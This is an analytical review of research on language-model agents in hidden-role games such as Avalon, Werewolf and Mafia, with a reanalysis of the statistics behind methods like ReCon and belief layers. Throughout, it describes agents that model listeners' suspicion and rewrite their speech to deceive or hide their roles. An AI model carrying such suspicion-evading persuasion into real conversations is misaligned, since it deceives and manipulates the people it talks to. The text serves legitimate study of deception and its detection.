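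A player who minimizes listeners' total suspicion can still be eliminated. Suppose five listeners each vote against the speaker if their suspicion is above 0.5, and three votes are enough to eliminate. One statement would leave three listeners at 0.55 and two at zero, for a total of 1.65. Another would leave all five at 0.4, for a total of 2.0. Minimizing the total selects the first statement, which gets the speaker eliminated. The total also weights every listener equally, although the Assassin is the greatest threat to Merlin in Avalon.

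*The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes a small model trained to rewrite an agent's draft for its effect on the next speaker. In 500 games of each kind with mixed groups of agents, adding this rewriting step to ReAct raised its win rate in Werewolf from 17.5% to 22.6% as a villager and from 79.0% to 82.1% as a werewolf. In Avalon, the gain was much larger for the evil side (16.0% to 30.9%) than for the good side (70.5% to 73.1%). In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version with a single night, only the villagers gained. Across the three games, the rewriting step did not consistently help the deceptive side more.

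People also cast fewer votes against agents whose statements had been rewritten. Sixteen volunteers each played five games of Werewolf with six agents. ReAct received an average of 1.58 human votes per game without the rewriting and 1.08 with it, while a stronger agent's average fell from 0.54 to 0.39. Votes received are a more direct measure of suspicion than wins, although good detectors may also attract fewer votes because they are useful.

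### Why an innocent player can use the same objective

MultiMind uses the same formula whichever side the speaker is on. If a villager looks guilty and is voted out, the good side loses a vote and the werewolves remain undiscovered. An innocent player, like a werewolf, therefore has good reason to look for the statement that causes the least suspicion.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces a measure called belief misalignment, which tracks how far a speaker's statements move a listener's beliefs away from the truth. If a remark lowers a listener's probability that the speaker is evil from 40% to 20%, it moves the listener further from the truth when the speaker is evil and closer to it when the speaker is innocent.

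The −log ρ bonus that Aitchison and colleagues used rewards any fall in belief in the speaker's true role. For an evil player, hiding its role usually means avoiding suspicion, but an innocent player with this bonus would be rewarded for looking guilty. An innocent player's bonus would need the opposite sign, and Aitchison and colleagues suggest testing such an "honesty bonus" for the blue team.

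Even innocent players may deceive to avoid suspicion. The green soldier in Rescue the General received no bonus and had nothing to do with the general, yet it increasingly learned to disguise its role during training. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun posing as green, which made blue hostile to green soldiers, so green had to hide its role to survive.

If both sides choose their words this way, a reassuring statement becomes weak evidence of innocence. Braverman and colleagues argued similarly about voting that evil players can copy whatever procedure the good players follow. A player trying to detect deception then has to ask why the speaker wanted to sound reassuring. Saad and colleagues describe the result as an escalation in which the deceiver models the target's beliefs and the detector has to model how the deceiver does so.

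A player can also use the forecast to attract suspicion. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who belongs to neither side and wins only by being voted out. In MultiMind's terms, the Jester wants to raise the villagers' suspicion that it is a werewolf while keeping the real werewolves from guessing its role. The werewolves lose if the Jester wins, so they should protect it from being voted out if they realize what it is doing.

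Mittal ran 60 ten-player games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3, with one model playing every seat in each game. The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the two werewolves 8%. In half the games, the Jester had lessons written from earlier games. One lesson DeepSeek recorded was to look like a werewolf by voting against someone other than the main suspect, but only after that suspect had gone.

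In 60–70% of the GPT-4.1 games, the werewolves helped the Jester win by voting it out on the first day. Mittal calls this strictly self-defeating, which is a little harsh because the werewolves do not know who the Jester is. But they do know that a suspicious player outside their own pair must be either the Jester or an innocent player, and eliminating the Jester loses them the game.

In a further test with GPT-4.1, Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager. The villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% of similar games with the Jester. Simply voting for the most suspicious player worked well only without the Jester, who wants to look suspicious.

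### How well agents know who suspects them

All these methods depend on the forecast being roughly right. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) tested agents' second-order beliefs directly in seven-player games of Mafia. After each public statement, the system copies every surviving agent's record of the conversation and uses the copy to ask the agent privately which roles the others have, whom it suspects most and who it thinks suspects it. The agent then continues playing from the original record, which contains neither the questions nor the answers.

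The questioning had no clear effect on who won. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with the questions and 89 of 120 without them, but with so few games, a difference of about 10 percentage points would be hard to rule out.

Karpov and colleagues then compared each agent's prediction of whether another player suspected it with what that player reported at the same moment. Across 5,301 such pairs from 30 Russian-language games with DeepSeek models, the agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, 2.6 times as often as the other players reported it (420 times). At most 420 of the predictions of suspicion can have been correct, so at least 62% were wrong by this measure.

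| Games | Pairs compared | Predicted suspicion relative to reported suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with DeepSeek, in Russian | 5,301 | 2.63 times |
| 10 more with DeepSeek | 7,634 | 1.53 times |
| 74 with GPT-4o-mini | 57,981 | 1.62 times |

The error is in the same direction in all three batches, but the scoring rule probably exaggerates it. A player counts as suspecting someone only if it labels them as Mafia with at least 50% confidence. In the first round of the 30 DeepSeek games, innocent players answered "Unknown" to 91.6% of the questions about roles. These answers count as neutral even if the player has vague doubts.

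In one recorded game, the scoring rule missed an agent's suspicion of another player. After two Mafia members criticized a player called Gray, an agent called Bailey named Gray as its top suspect but continued to label Gray a villager with 75% confidence. Bailey later voted to eliminate Gray. The rule counts Bailey as trusting Gray, so if Gray had predicted Bailey's suspicion, the rule would have scored that useful warning as an error.

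The suspicion rankings would be a better standard. In the 30 DeepSeek games, agents voted against the player at the top of their last ranking in 176 of 204 cases (86%), compared with about 24% for a random choice. The match was weaker in the second DeepSeek batch (28 of 47) and almost perfect with GPT-4o-mini (452 of 456). A player who correctly forecast others' rankings would therefore know a good deal about the coming vote.

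The answers are also not fully stable. When Karpov and colleagues repeated the question about the top suspect five times at each of nine saved points, 42 of 90 pairs of answers disagreed. All the disagreements came from introductions and nights, when agents had less information or were not debating. There were none at the three points during discussion or voting, but three points are too few to show that answers are stable in those phases. The answers are also self-reports, which may not reflect what drives an agent's behavior.

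Even an accurate forecast may come too late to help. Karpov and colleagues took eight decisions in which an agent had voted against an innocent player and replaced the agent's statement with each of 19 varied alternatives. They then continued the game once from each version, including the original. The villagers won only 9 of the 160 continuations. This is only a rough indication of how much one statement can change, because some alternatives also changed the vote, and with one continuation per version, chance could strongly affect the result.

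### What a wrong forecast costs

A liar who expects too much suspicion may answer a charge that nobody has made, accuse someone as a distraction, or turn on a partner who was not in danger. In Avalon, it may pass up a chance to sabotage a mission. These moves all have drawbacks, although a cautious liar may also survive longer than a careless one. Expecting too little suspicion is the more obvious danger, because the liar keeps repeating a story that the others no longer believe.

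An honest player who wrongly thinks it is suspected can act in ways that make others suspect it. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), which compares deception by language models and by people in Mafia, includes explanations from a language model that tried to identify the Mafia from game records. For one player, the model listed a "defensive stance" and attempts to redirect suspicion among the "red flags typical of mafia behavior". In another game, it mistook an innocent player called Elliot for the second Mafia member, partly because Elliot had kept accusing the same two people and might have been deflecting attention.

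In the 30 DeepSeek games reported by Karpov and colleagues, at most 420 predictions of suspicion were right and at least 685 were wrong. An agent that defended itself after every such prediction would gain on average only if a defense helped with a suspicious listener at least 1.6 times as much as it hurt with an unsuspicious one. These counts combine predictions by Mafia members and innocent players, so they do not show which side overestimates suspicion more.

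Mistakes by honest players can also make liars harder to find. Suppose a villager in a seven-player game with two Mafia members initially gives each opponent a 1/3 probability of being Mafia. If half of all Mafia members sound defensive and only 10% of innocent players do, a defensive remark raises that probability to 71%. If unnecessary worry makes 30% of innocent players sound defensive, the same remark raises it to only 45%. A detector that still treats defensiveness as a strong sign of guilt will then vote out more innocent players, and even a detector that adjusts correctly will learn less from the remark.

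## Recursive contemplation in Avalon

*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2023) introduced recursive contemplation (ReCon), which prompts an agent's language model to consider what the other players are likely to think and then revise its speech. The 2024 version of the paper added more baselines, significance tests and a second benchmark. ReCon uses the agent's own model throughout, whereas MultiMind forecasts suspicion with a separately trained model.

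Models in 2023 struggled to spot lies and keep secrets. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the Assassin argued that the team should replace a good player with an evil one, for balance and to expose the evil side. A Loyal Servant using chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, agreed that an evil player could improve the mission's chances. In another example, Merlin revealed its role by starting its explanation for objecting to a teammate with "As Merlin". ReCon is designed to prevent both kinds of mistake through prompts alone.

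### From guessing roles to speaking

H is the public record of the game, I is the player's private information, and G is the player's latest guesses about the others' roles. The symbol ~ means that the language model generates the item on the left from the items in the brackets, and a prime marks an updated version. The agent goes through five steps before each speech.

1. Guess the roles: G′ ~ Guess(H, I, G)
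2. Think in private: T ~ Think(H, I, G′)
3. Draft a speech: S ~ Speak(T, G′, H, I)
4. Imagine how the other roles would hear the draft: O ~ Listen(S, I, H)
5. Revise the thought and the speech: T′, S′ ~ Refine(T, S, H, O, I)

Only the revised speech S′ joins the public record. The agent keeps the new guesses G′ as the starting point for its next turn. One prompt covers steps 2 and 3, so a turn takes four prompts. Wang and colleagues call steps 1 to 3 formulation contemplation and steps 4 and 5 refinement contemplation. Step 1 supplies the first-order beliefs and step 4 the second-order beliefs.

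The earlier example, in which Player 6 is Merlin and Player 1 is Morgana, goes through the steps as follows.

| Step | Merlin's turn |
|---|---|
| Guess | Player 1 is evil, as Merlin has known from the start |
| Think | Merlin should be careful |
| Draft | Player 1 can join the team despite being evil |
| Listen | A hint about Player 1's role would expose Merlin |
| Refine | In private: keep Player 1 off the team without being obvious. Aloud: Player 1 seems a bit suspicious after the last failed mission |

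The draft reveals what only Merlin and the evil players know, and it lets Morgana onto the team. The revision corrects both mistakes, but only the first correction depends on thinking about the listeners.

A ReCon agent's beliefs are much cruder than a Bayesian detector's. In step 1, the agent must mark each guess "Certain" or "Unknown", so it cannot record that one player is 28% likely to be evil and another 57%. In step 4, it predicts how each role, rather than each player, would react, without the guesses from step 1 as input. An agent that suspects Player 3 of being the Assassin therefore has no direct way to use that suspicion when it imagines the Assassin's reaction. This matters little to Merlin, who has to hide from the Assassin whoever that is, but more to a servant who needs to win over a particular doubter.

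### The price of hiding Merlin

A longer example from Wang and colleagues' game records shows that concealment can have drawbacks. Player 1 is the Assassin, Player 2 is Merlin and Player 6 is Morgana. Players 1 and 2 completed the first mission, and the second failed with Players 1, 2 and 3 on the team. Player 4 now proposes a team of Players 1, 2, 4 and 5.

With chain of thought, Merlin singled out the two evil players by remarking that Players 1 and 6 had been quiet. With ReCon, Merlin suggested a "revised" team of the same four players, including the Assassin, and said that the group could keep observing Player 1.

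Wang and colleagues present the second speech as good strategy, and it does hide Merlin well. But they prompt evil players to sabotage missions by default, even at the risk of exposure, so a team that includes the Assassin would probably fail. The evil side would then need only one more failed mission to win.

This praise is hard to reconcile with their criticism of another agent, Percival, who knew that Players 1 and 2 were Merlin and Morgana but not which was which. When Player 1 proposed a team of Players 1 and 2, Percival could not tell them apart. Wang and colleagues say that a skilled human would at once identify Player 1 as Morgana, since Merlin would never propose a team with a known evil player, but ReCon's Merlin did propose such a team. If Morgana would make such a proposal 50% of the time and Merlin 10% of the time, Percival should be 83% sure that the proposer is Morgana. If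 Merlin does it 25% of the time in order to hide, the figure falls to 67%. Fooling the Assassin in this way also makes it harder for Percival to help Merlin.

### Results with ChatGPT and Claude 2

In the main experiment, all four good players used the method being tested, and the two evil players used chain of thought. Each version played about 20 games. With ChatGPT, the good side won 83.3% of its games using ReCon and 15.0% using chain of thought. With Claude 2, the win rates were 78.9% and 47.4%. Wang and colleagues then extended the Claude test to about 40 games per method, and the win rates fell slightly, to 73.7% and 45.0%.

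These percentages match whole numbers of games, such as 15 wins out of 18 for ReCon with ChatGPT and 3 out of 20 for chain of thought. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61–94% and 5–36%. The difference is too large to be due to luck, but its size is uncertain. The extra Claude games are a useful check because they were played after the first result was known. Inferring the counts in the same way gives ReCon 13 wins in its 19 new games (68%) and chain of thought 9 in 21 (43%).

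Wang and colleagues also removed parts of ReCon one at a time. The p-values in the table compare each version with chain of thought. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

| Good side's method | ChatGPT: p-value | Claude 2: p-value | Claude 2: wins, about 20 games | Claude 2: wins, about 40 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReCon | 0.00003 | 0.048 | 78.9% | 73.7% |
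| No guessing of roles | 0.032 | 0.65 | 55.0% | 52.6% |
| No imagined listeners | 0.043 | 0.34 | 63.2% | 60.0% |
| No refinement stage | 0.018 | 0.083 | 75.0% | 63.9% |
| No formulation stage | 0.0005 | 0.53 | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Chain of thought | – | – | 47.4% | 45.0% |

With ChatGPT, every reduced version of the method still beat chain of thought significantly (p < 0.05), but with Claude 2 only the full method did, and it barely met that threshold.

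These p-values don't show whether each step matters, because they don't come from comparing full ReCon with the version that lacks that step. In the longer Claude test, performance fell by 21 percentage points without the role guesses and by 14 without the imagined listeners. Standard tests on the implied numbers of games give p-values of about 0.06 and 0.2, respectively. The role guesses probably helped Claude, but the evidence that the imagined listeners helped is weaker.

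Small changes in these win rates mean very little. When Wang and colleagues asked the ChatGPT agents to talk more like people, the win rate dropped from 83.3% to 77.8%, a difference of one game in 18.

### How the speeches compared

Wang and colleagues also compared individual speeches, because wins don't show what changed in the agents' play. For each turn taken by a good player in 20 games, they generated a speech with each of four methods, more than 2,300 speeches in all. GPT-4 then chose the better of two speeches on each of six qualities: concealment, logic, contribution to the team's success, persuasiveness, information and creativity.

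ReCon beat chain of thought on all six ratings, but its persuasiveness score was lower than Wang and colleagues had expected. They attributed this to the private thinking stage, which made speeches more concise and removed rousing lines such as "Let's unite!" The ratings don't measure whether such lines sway other language models.

Wang and colleagues found that adding role guesses to a version with no refinement stage improved almost every quality but, surprisingly, made concealment worse. This is probably because an agent that has just written down everyone's role has more to reveal, and no later step checks its message for leaks. In versions without the formulation stage, having the agent imagine its listeners also improved most qualities but harmed concealment. Only the full method improved both reasoning and concealment.

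Twelve people who knew Avalon each checked 18 of GPT-4's judgments, and they agreed fully or mostly with 158 of the 216 (73%). The reviewers saw GPT-4's scores before giving their own opinions, which weakens this support. GPT-4 also wrote the refined speeches in ChatGPT's version of ReCon, so its scores may be biased toward its own style.

### A test with right answers

Players in Avalon rarely have a single correct thing to say, so Wang and colleagues also used BigToM, a set of short stories with questions about what the characters believe and will do. In one story, Noor thinks a pitcher contains oat milk, but a coworker has replaced the oat milk with almond milk. A model has to keep Noor's belief separate from the facts.

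They ran this test on three sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model that could not play Avalon because it failed to give its votes in the required format. They compared ReCon with chain of thought and with tree of thoughts, which generates several plans and rates them before choosing one. ReCon beat both at every size. The table gives the scores for the two smaller sizes.

| Method | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters |
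|---|---|---|
| No added reasoning | 52% | 73% |
| Chain of thought | 68% | 74% |
| Tree of thoughts | 66% | 72% |
| ReCon, first stage only | 69% | 73% |
| Full ReCon | 74% | 84% |

The 7-billion-parameter model's score for full ReCon is approximate because the paper gives one of its six components as 70% in one table and 79% in another.

ReCon's first stage, which includes the guesses about other minds, did no better than chain of thought, so the whole gain came from the second stage. The stories have no opponents to hide from, so the second stage may have worked here mainly as a chance to correct mistakes. But extra computation alone was not enough. Tree of thoughts produced five plans at each of two levels and rated each plan five times, but did slightly worse than chain of thought.

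### Whether belief reasoning caused the gain

ReCon changed several things at once, so a higher win rate does not by itself show that reasoning about beliefs was responsible.

The most obvious difference between the methods was the model. In the ChatGPT games, ReCon used GPT-3.5 to write its first thoughts and drafts and the stronger GPT-4 to refine them, while the chain-of-thought baseline used only GPT-3.5. When Wang and colleagues ran chain of thought entirely on GPT-4, its win rate rose from 15.0% to 40.0%, closing 25 of the 68 percentage points between the two methods. The remaining 43 points are hard to attribute to the model, since ReCon used GPT-4 for only part of the work. If ReCon won 15 of 18 games and the GPT-4 baseline won 8 of 20, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 1% of the time.

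Two other results support the same conclusion. The Claude games did not mix models, and ReCon still led by 29 points in the longer test. The ChatGPT version without a refinement stage would not have used GPT-4 either, if the models divided the work as described, and it beat chain of thought on GPT-3.5 (p = 0.018).

ReCon also makes more calls to the model than chain of thought does, so perhaps any procedure that lets an agent reconsider its speech would work as well. The Claude results are weak evidence against this. An agent that revised its draft without imagining the listeners won 60.0% of its games, while one that did not revise at all won 63.9%. An agent that skipped only the role guesses won 52.6%, although it still thought in private, imagined the listeners and revised. These differences are small, and a fair test would give chain of thought the same number of calls to use for ordinary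 revision. Wang and colleagues found that ReCon won more often than tree of thoughts in Avalon, but tree of thoughts uses its extra computation to choose among plans, which is a different task from checking a speech for leaks.

A third possibility is that the agents benefited mainly from having somewhere private to think. Wang and colleagues explain part of ReCon's concealment this way, saying that models tend to repeat information from their prompts and that a private thought lets them do so without telling the other players. The speech ratings fit this explanation, because agents that thought privately without guessing roles were rated better at concealing information than those that also guessed roles. The missing comparison is full games in which chain-of-thought agents have a private notebook but no instructions to consider other minds.

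Even if belief reasoning did cause the gain, the good side need not have become better at detecting evil players, because its wins also depend on hiding Merlin. If m is the share of games in which it completes three missions, and a is the share of those games in which the Assassin finds Merlin, then

good side's win rate = m × (1 − a).

The second factor can be large. In the human games collected for *InMind*, the evil side found Merlin in 41% of the 22 games that reached an assassination attempt, including seven with early attempts. At that rate, even a good side that never lost on missions would win 59% of its games.

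In the six-player game, an Assassin guessing at random finds Merlin a quarter of the time, so a good side that always completed its missions would win 75% of games. ReCon's win rate was higher, at 83.3%, but over 18 games the difference could be luck. Its teams must have completed their missions in at least 83.3% of games, and the Assassin apparently did no better than chance.

The 15.0% for chain of thought is much harder to interpret. Its teams may have completed few missions, or they may have completed as many as ReCon's teams and then lost Merlin in 82% of those games (83.3% × (1 − 0.82) is about 15%). The second explanation is plausible for a Merlin who says "As Merlin" in public. The win rates alone therefore don't show whether ReCon improved detection greatly or not at all. Some records do show better detection. In one, a servant using ReCon correctly concluded that Player 4 was evil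 after two failed missions, while a servant using chain of thought wanted to put Player 4 back on the team for "balance". But Wang and colleagues selected these examples to illustrate the method.

The evil players were also unusually easy to catch, because their prompt made sabotage the default. A ReCon team that performed well against them might do much worse against opponents who let early missions succeed.

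### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have used a model from 2025 or 2026 to repeat the original comparison of ReCon with chain of thought in the six-role game. Saad and colleagues used an adapted ReCon prompt with GPT-5.4, but only to write reasoning traces for scripted games.

The closest thing to a replication is the comparison by Rahimirad and colleagues, which ran ReCon on GPT-4.1. The games left out Merlin, so the good side had no secret to protect and its wins depended much more on detection. Playing the good side, ReCon won an average of 30% of its games against the three kinds of language-model opponent, compared with 65% for DeepSeek-R1 and 27% for o4-mini. ReCon's votes on proposed teams also became less accurate in the fifth round, when the record of the game is longest.

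ReCon therefore did about as well at detection as a small reasoning model and much worse than a large one. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, so they already do some of what ReCon's prompts were meant to add. The result suggests that much of ReCon's success in 2023 depended on weak opponents, hiding Merlin, or both. It does not show that the prompts are useless, because Rahimirad and colleagues did not report results for GPT-4.1 with plain chain of thought.

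More computation can also change how models play, even without instructions about beliefs. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) had GPT-5.1 fill all five seats in Avalon and varied its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it responds. Decisions took an average of 7.5 seconds at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. Evil players let early missions succeed to build trust in 9 of the 12 games at medium or high effort (75%), compared with 27 (36%) of 76 other games, all at low effort.

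The setting therefore seems to bring out a strategy that requires some idea of what others will believe. But the experiment that varied effort had only 18 games, and evil players never used the strategy in its six low-effort games. The 76 comparison games came from other parts of the study, and some differed in whether players remembered earlier games. A future test of ReCon would need to hold reasoning effort constant, or researchers could mistake the effect of longer thinking for the effect of the prompts.

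Prompted reasoning can also make a model play worse. Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, tested several prompting methods in Secret Hitler, a board game in which a liberal majority faces a hidden fascist minority. The five-player version has three Liberals, one Fascist and one Hitler. In each round, a president nominates a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president secretly draws three policy cards, discards one and hands two to the chancellor, who enacts one. A fascist policy can result from an unlucky draw, so a disloyal player who helped enact one can blame the cards. The liberal side wins by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascist side wins by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three fascist policies have been enacted.

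One player, using Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, won 55.8% of its games without added reasoning. With chain of thought, it reasoned before each action, and with memory, it was given its earlier reflections and choices. The table shows how each addition changed the win rate, in percentage points.

| Added to Llama 3.3 | All roles | As Liberal | As Fascist | As Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
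| Chain of thought | −11.1 | −7.8 | −23.3 | −8.7 |
| Memory | +0.7 | −2.3 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
| Both | −1.3 | +3.9 | −19.6 | −5.7 |

The model did not get better at identifying roles either. As a Liberal, it identified 43.1% of the other players' roles without added reasoning, 43.0% with chain of thought, 38.8% with memory and 37.5% with both, although it won the most games as a Liberal with both.

Bauer suggests that the model may have confused itself by thinking too long, or that its lengthy reasoning buried important details. The results are too noisy to show which of these explanations is right. Each setup had more than 100 games, but if the total was close to 100, only about 20 were played as the Fascist. The setup with chain of thought and memory won 54.5% here, while Llama's default setup, which also included both, won 46.0% in a separate comparison of models.

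The experiment also gave clever speech little chance to matter. The other four players were simple programs that decided whom to trust from reputation scores, which they updated according to what others did. A language model wrote their chat messages, but chat did not drive their decisions. Llama used chain of thought only to choose its actions and wrote its messages without it. Bauer's results are therefore a reason for caution about adding generic reasoning prompts to a model's decisions, but they provide little evidence about ReCon's main idea of checking a speech against the beliefs of the people who will hear it.

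## Giving belief reasoning to one side, the other, or both

With ChatGPT, ReCon raised the good side's win rate from 15.0% to 83.3%, but the evil players in those games used only chain of thought. Wang and colleagues found that the same prompts also helped the evil side. The added reasoning improved both deception and detection, but these results don't show which side would win more often if every player used it.

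Every win for one side is a loss for the other, so the size of a gain depends on the opponent that the researchers choose. When neither side used ReCon, the evil side already won 85.0% of its games, so it could have gained at most 15 percentage points against that good side. When Wang and colleagues tested ReCon on the evil side, they also gave it to the good side, which left the evil side much more room to improve.

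Equal gains measured separately for each side also may not cancel out when both sides have the added reasoning, so that case has to be tested directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good side wins 40% of games when neither side has the reasoning, 60% when only the good side has it and 20% when only the evil side has it. Each side gains 20 percentage points. With the reasoning on both sides, the good side might still win 55% of games if the method helps listeners detect the lies it helps speakers invent. It might also win only 25% if players who look for hidden motives start to suspect the wrong people.

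### The two-by-two comparison

A two-by-two comparison runs the same game under four conditions, with the added reasoning given to neither side, the good side only, the evil side only, and both. Write G for the good side's win rate in each condition. Then

good side's gain = G(good only) − G(neither), or G(both) − G(evil only)

evil side's gain = G(neither) − G(evil only), or G(good only) − G(both)

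net change = G(both) − G(neither).

Each side's gain from the added reasoning can be measured against opponents who also have it or against opponents who don't. A positive net change means the good side does better when both sides use the method than when neither does. Because the rules are the same in all four conditions, the net change is meaningful even without knowing how well random voting would do.

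One pair of gains is enough to calculate the net change:

[G(good only) − G(neither)] − [G(good only) − G(both)] = G(both) − G(neither).

The first bracket is the good side's gain against opponents without the method, and the second is the evil side's gain against opponents with it. If both gains are measured against opponents without the method, subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change.

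### ReCon on the evil side

The ChatGPT results from Wang and colleagues fill three of the four conditions. The table shows the good side's win rate.

| | Evil side uses chain of thought | Evil side uses ReCon |
|---|---|---|
| Good side uses chain of thought | 15.0% | Not reported |
| Good side uses ReCon | 83.3% | 19.4% as printed, probably 29.4% |

An evil side with chain of thought therefore won about 16.7% of its games against a good side with ReCon. That matchup is also the baseline for testing ReCon on the evil side. When the evil side used ReCon too, it won 70.6%, a gain of about 54 points (p = 0.0016). The good side gained 68 points from ReCon.

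In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues compare games in which neither side used ReCon with games in which both did. When both used it, the good side's win rate rose from 15.0% to 19.4%, and the evil side's fell from 85.0% to 70.6%. They conclude that ReCon is relatively more useful for detecting deception than for practicing it.

The last pair of figures adds up to 90%. Avalon has no draws, and the paper does not explain the missing 10 percentage points. The October 2023 version by Wang and colleagues has the same two numbers as the published version.

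The good side's printed 19.4% is most likely a misprint for 29.4%. The evil side's 70.6% matches 12 wins in 17 games, which fits the usual batch of about 20. If the good side won the other five, its rate was 29.4%, which differs from the printed figure by one digit. Abandoned games would not explain 19.4%, because no batch of fewer than 31 games can produce that percentage. The published p-value of 0.0016 also fits, since a simple test comparing 12 wins in 17 games with 3 in 18 gives about 0.001.

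Neither figure can support the conclusion. A rise from 15.0% to 19.4% is less than one extra win in 20 games. A rise to 29.4% would be larger, but with 3 wins in 20 games and 5 in 17, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −12 to +41 percentage points. An experiment would need about 130 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 15.0% to 29.4%, and about 1,150 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 19.4%.

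Even if the rise were well established, it could reflect ReCon's use of GPT-4 to revise speeches, or better hiding of Merlin, rather than better detection.

### What helped the liars

On the evil side, ReCon still beat chain of thought when Wang and colleagues removed the role guesses (p = 0.011), the imagined listeners (p = 0.007) or the whole formulation stage (p = 0.007). It showed no clear advantage only when they removed the refinement stage (p = 0.55).

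This pattern gives little support to the idea that second-order beliefs made the evil players better liars. An evil side that revised its speeches without imagining how others would hear them still did well. GPT-4 revised the speeches, so the benefit may have come from a stronger model editing each one. The comparison is indirect, because each test measures the difference from chain of thought, not from full ReCon. Wang and colleagues note that the two belief steps mattered more on the good side and refinement more on the evil side. That makes sense for the role guesses at least, since evil players already know their partner and mainly need to find Merlin.

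The game records show what the evil players were trying to do. In one game, the Assassin privately decides to build trust and to avoid fully accepting or rejecting a proposed team of two good players. It tells the group that both seem good choices for now but that they should not rush to conclusions. Nothing in the statement is false, and a good player might easily have made it.

Another record shows how a good player's concealment can help a deceiver. Morgana opens the game by proposing a team of itself and Percival. Merlin objects only vaguely, suggesting players who have raised no concerns but naming none. Percival, who cannot tell Morgana from Merlin, backs the proposal and says it hopes the other player, the real Merlin, will contribute more. This is one way the two sides' gains may not cancel out.

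The missing condition would show how well agents using ReCon deceive listeners that use only chain of thought. No later study has run it. The GRAIL experiments included games in which both sides used ReCon but none in which neither did, so the net change is unknown there too.

### A belief layer for Werewolf

Gao and colleagues ran all four conditions in July 2026, with far more games. They used a separate program, a belief layer, to track beliefs instead of prompting the model to reason about them. For each agent, the belief layer stores the probability that each of the other players has each role. An agent with access sees a summary, such as its top suspects, and its prompt describes this as a subjective signal and not the truth. The language model still decides what to say and do.

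The game has nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter, who can sometimes shoot another player on dying. DeepSeek's chat model played all nine. The game engine sent each agent only the information that its role allowed. The study covers 1,080 games, 700 of them in the four conditions and the rest in tests of variants.

The layer reacts to events such as claims, votes, deaths and the seer's checks. When event e comes from source s, observer i changes its belief b that player j has role r as follows:

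Δ = w(e) × d(e, r) × c_i(s)

logit(new b) = logit(old b) + Δ.

Here w is the strength of that type of evidence, d is its direction for the role in question, and c is how credible the observer finds the source. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Adding to the logit keeps the probability between 0 and 1 however much evidence accumulates.

For example, a villager starts by giving each of the eight other players a 3/8 probability (37.5%) of being a werewolf, which is a logit of −0.51. One player then claims to be the seer and says that Player 4 is a werewolf. With an invented strength of 2, a direction of +1 and a credibility of 0.8, Δ is 1.6 and the probability that Player 4 is a werewolf rises to 75%. With a credibility of only 0.2, Δ is 0.4 and the probability rises to 47%. A credibility of zero would leave the probability unchanged, and only a negative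 credibility would lower it.

The claim also changes beliefs about the speaker, who now looks more like the seer and more like a werewolf posing as the seer. A single suspicion score could not represent both changes. When an agent knows something for certain, as a werewolf knows its partners, the layer locks that belief so public events cannot change it.

Bayes' rule has the same additive form, but in place of Δ it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence is if the player has the role than if not. A Δ of 1.6 therefore corresponds to evidence that is about five times as likely if the player has the role. Gao and colleagues chose their factors by hand instead of fitting them to games, so the results are not true Bayesian probabilities. They left the values for a later release of the code.

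The layer covers only first-order beliefs about roles and some suspicions. It does not model what one player thinks another believes, so it is closer to ReCon's guesses about roles than to the way ReCon imagines its listeners.

### The good side gained when the werewolves had the layer

| Who had the belief layer | Games | Good side's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 200 | 20.5% | 14.9–26.1% |
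| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 18.3–32.3% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 23.9–38.7% |
| Both sides | 200 | 39.0% | 32.2–45.8% |

The werewolves would win most games under these rules even if everyone voted at random. Without special powers, the good side would have to vote out a werewolf in each of the first three votes, which random voting would achieve in 3/8 × 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/32 of games, or about 3%.

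The net change of 18.5 points in the good side's favor is statistically significant (p < 0.001). Gao and colleagues ran a pair of games on each of 200 random seeds, one with the layer on neither side and one with it on both. The good side won only with the layer in 58 pairs and only without it in 21. In the other 121, the same side won both games.

When only the werewolves received the layer, the good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 31.3%. This does not fit the simple explanation that better beliefs help whichever side has them, and help the good side more because it starts out knowing less. If that were correct, the layer should have helped the werewolves or at worst changed nothing. The next table shows how each side's own win rate changed, in percentage points, when it received the layer.

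| Side receiving the layer | Opponents without the layer | Opponents with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Good side | +4.8 | +7.7 |
| Werewolves | −10.8 | −13.7 |

On average, the good side gained 6.25 points from its own layer and the werewolves lost 12.25 from theirs. These add up to the net change of 18.5 points, about two-thirds of which came from the werewolves doing worse. Treating the four batches as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 19 points for the werewolves' average loss, and of just below zero to 13 points for the good side's average gain.

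Gao and colleagues emphasize that the werewolves' layer helped the good side more than its own layer did. This comparison, 31.3% against 25.3%, is weak evidence, because with 150 games in each condition chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time. There is stronger evidence that the layer harmed the werewolves, who did worse with it whether or not their opponents had it.

### Possible reasons for the werewolves' losses

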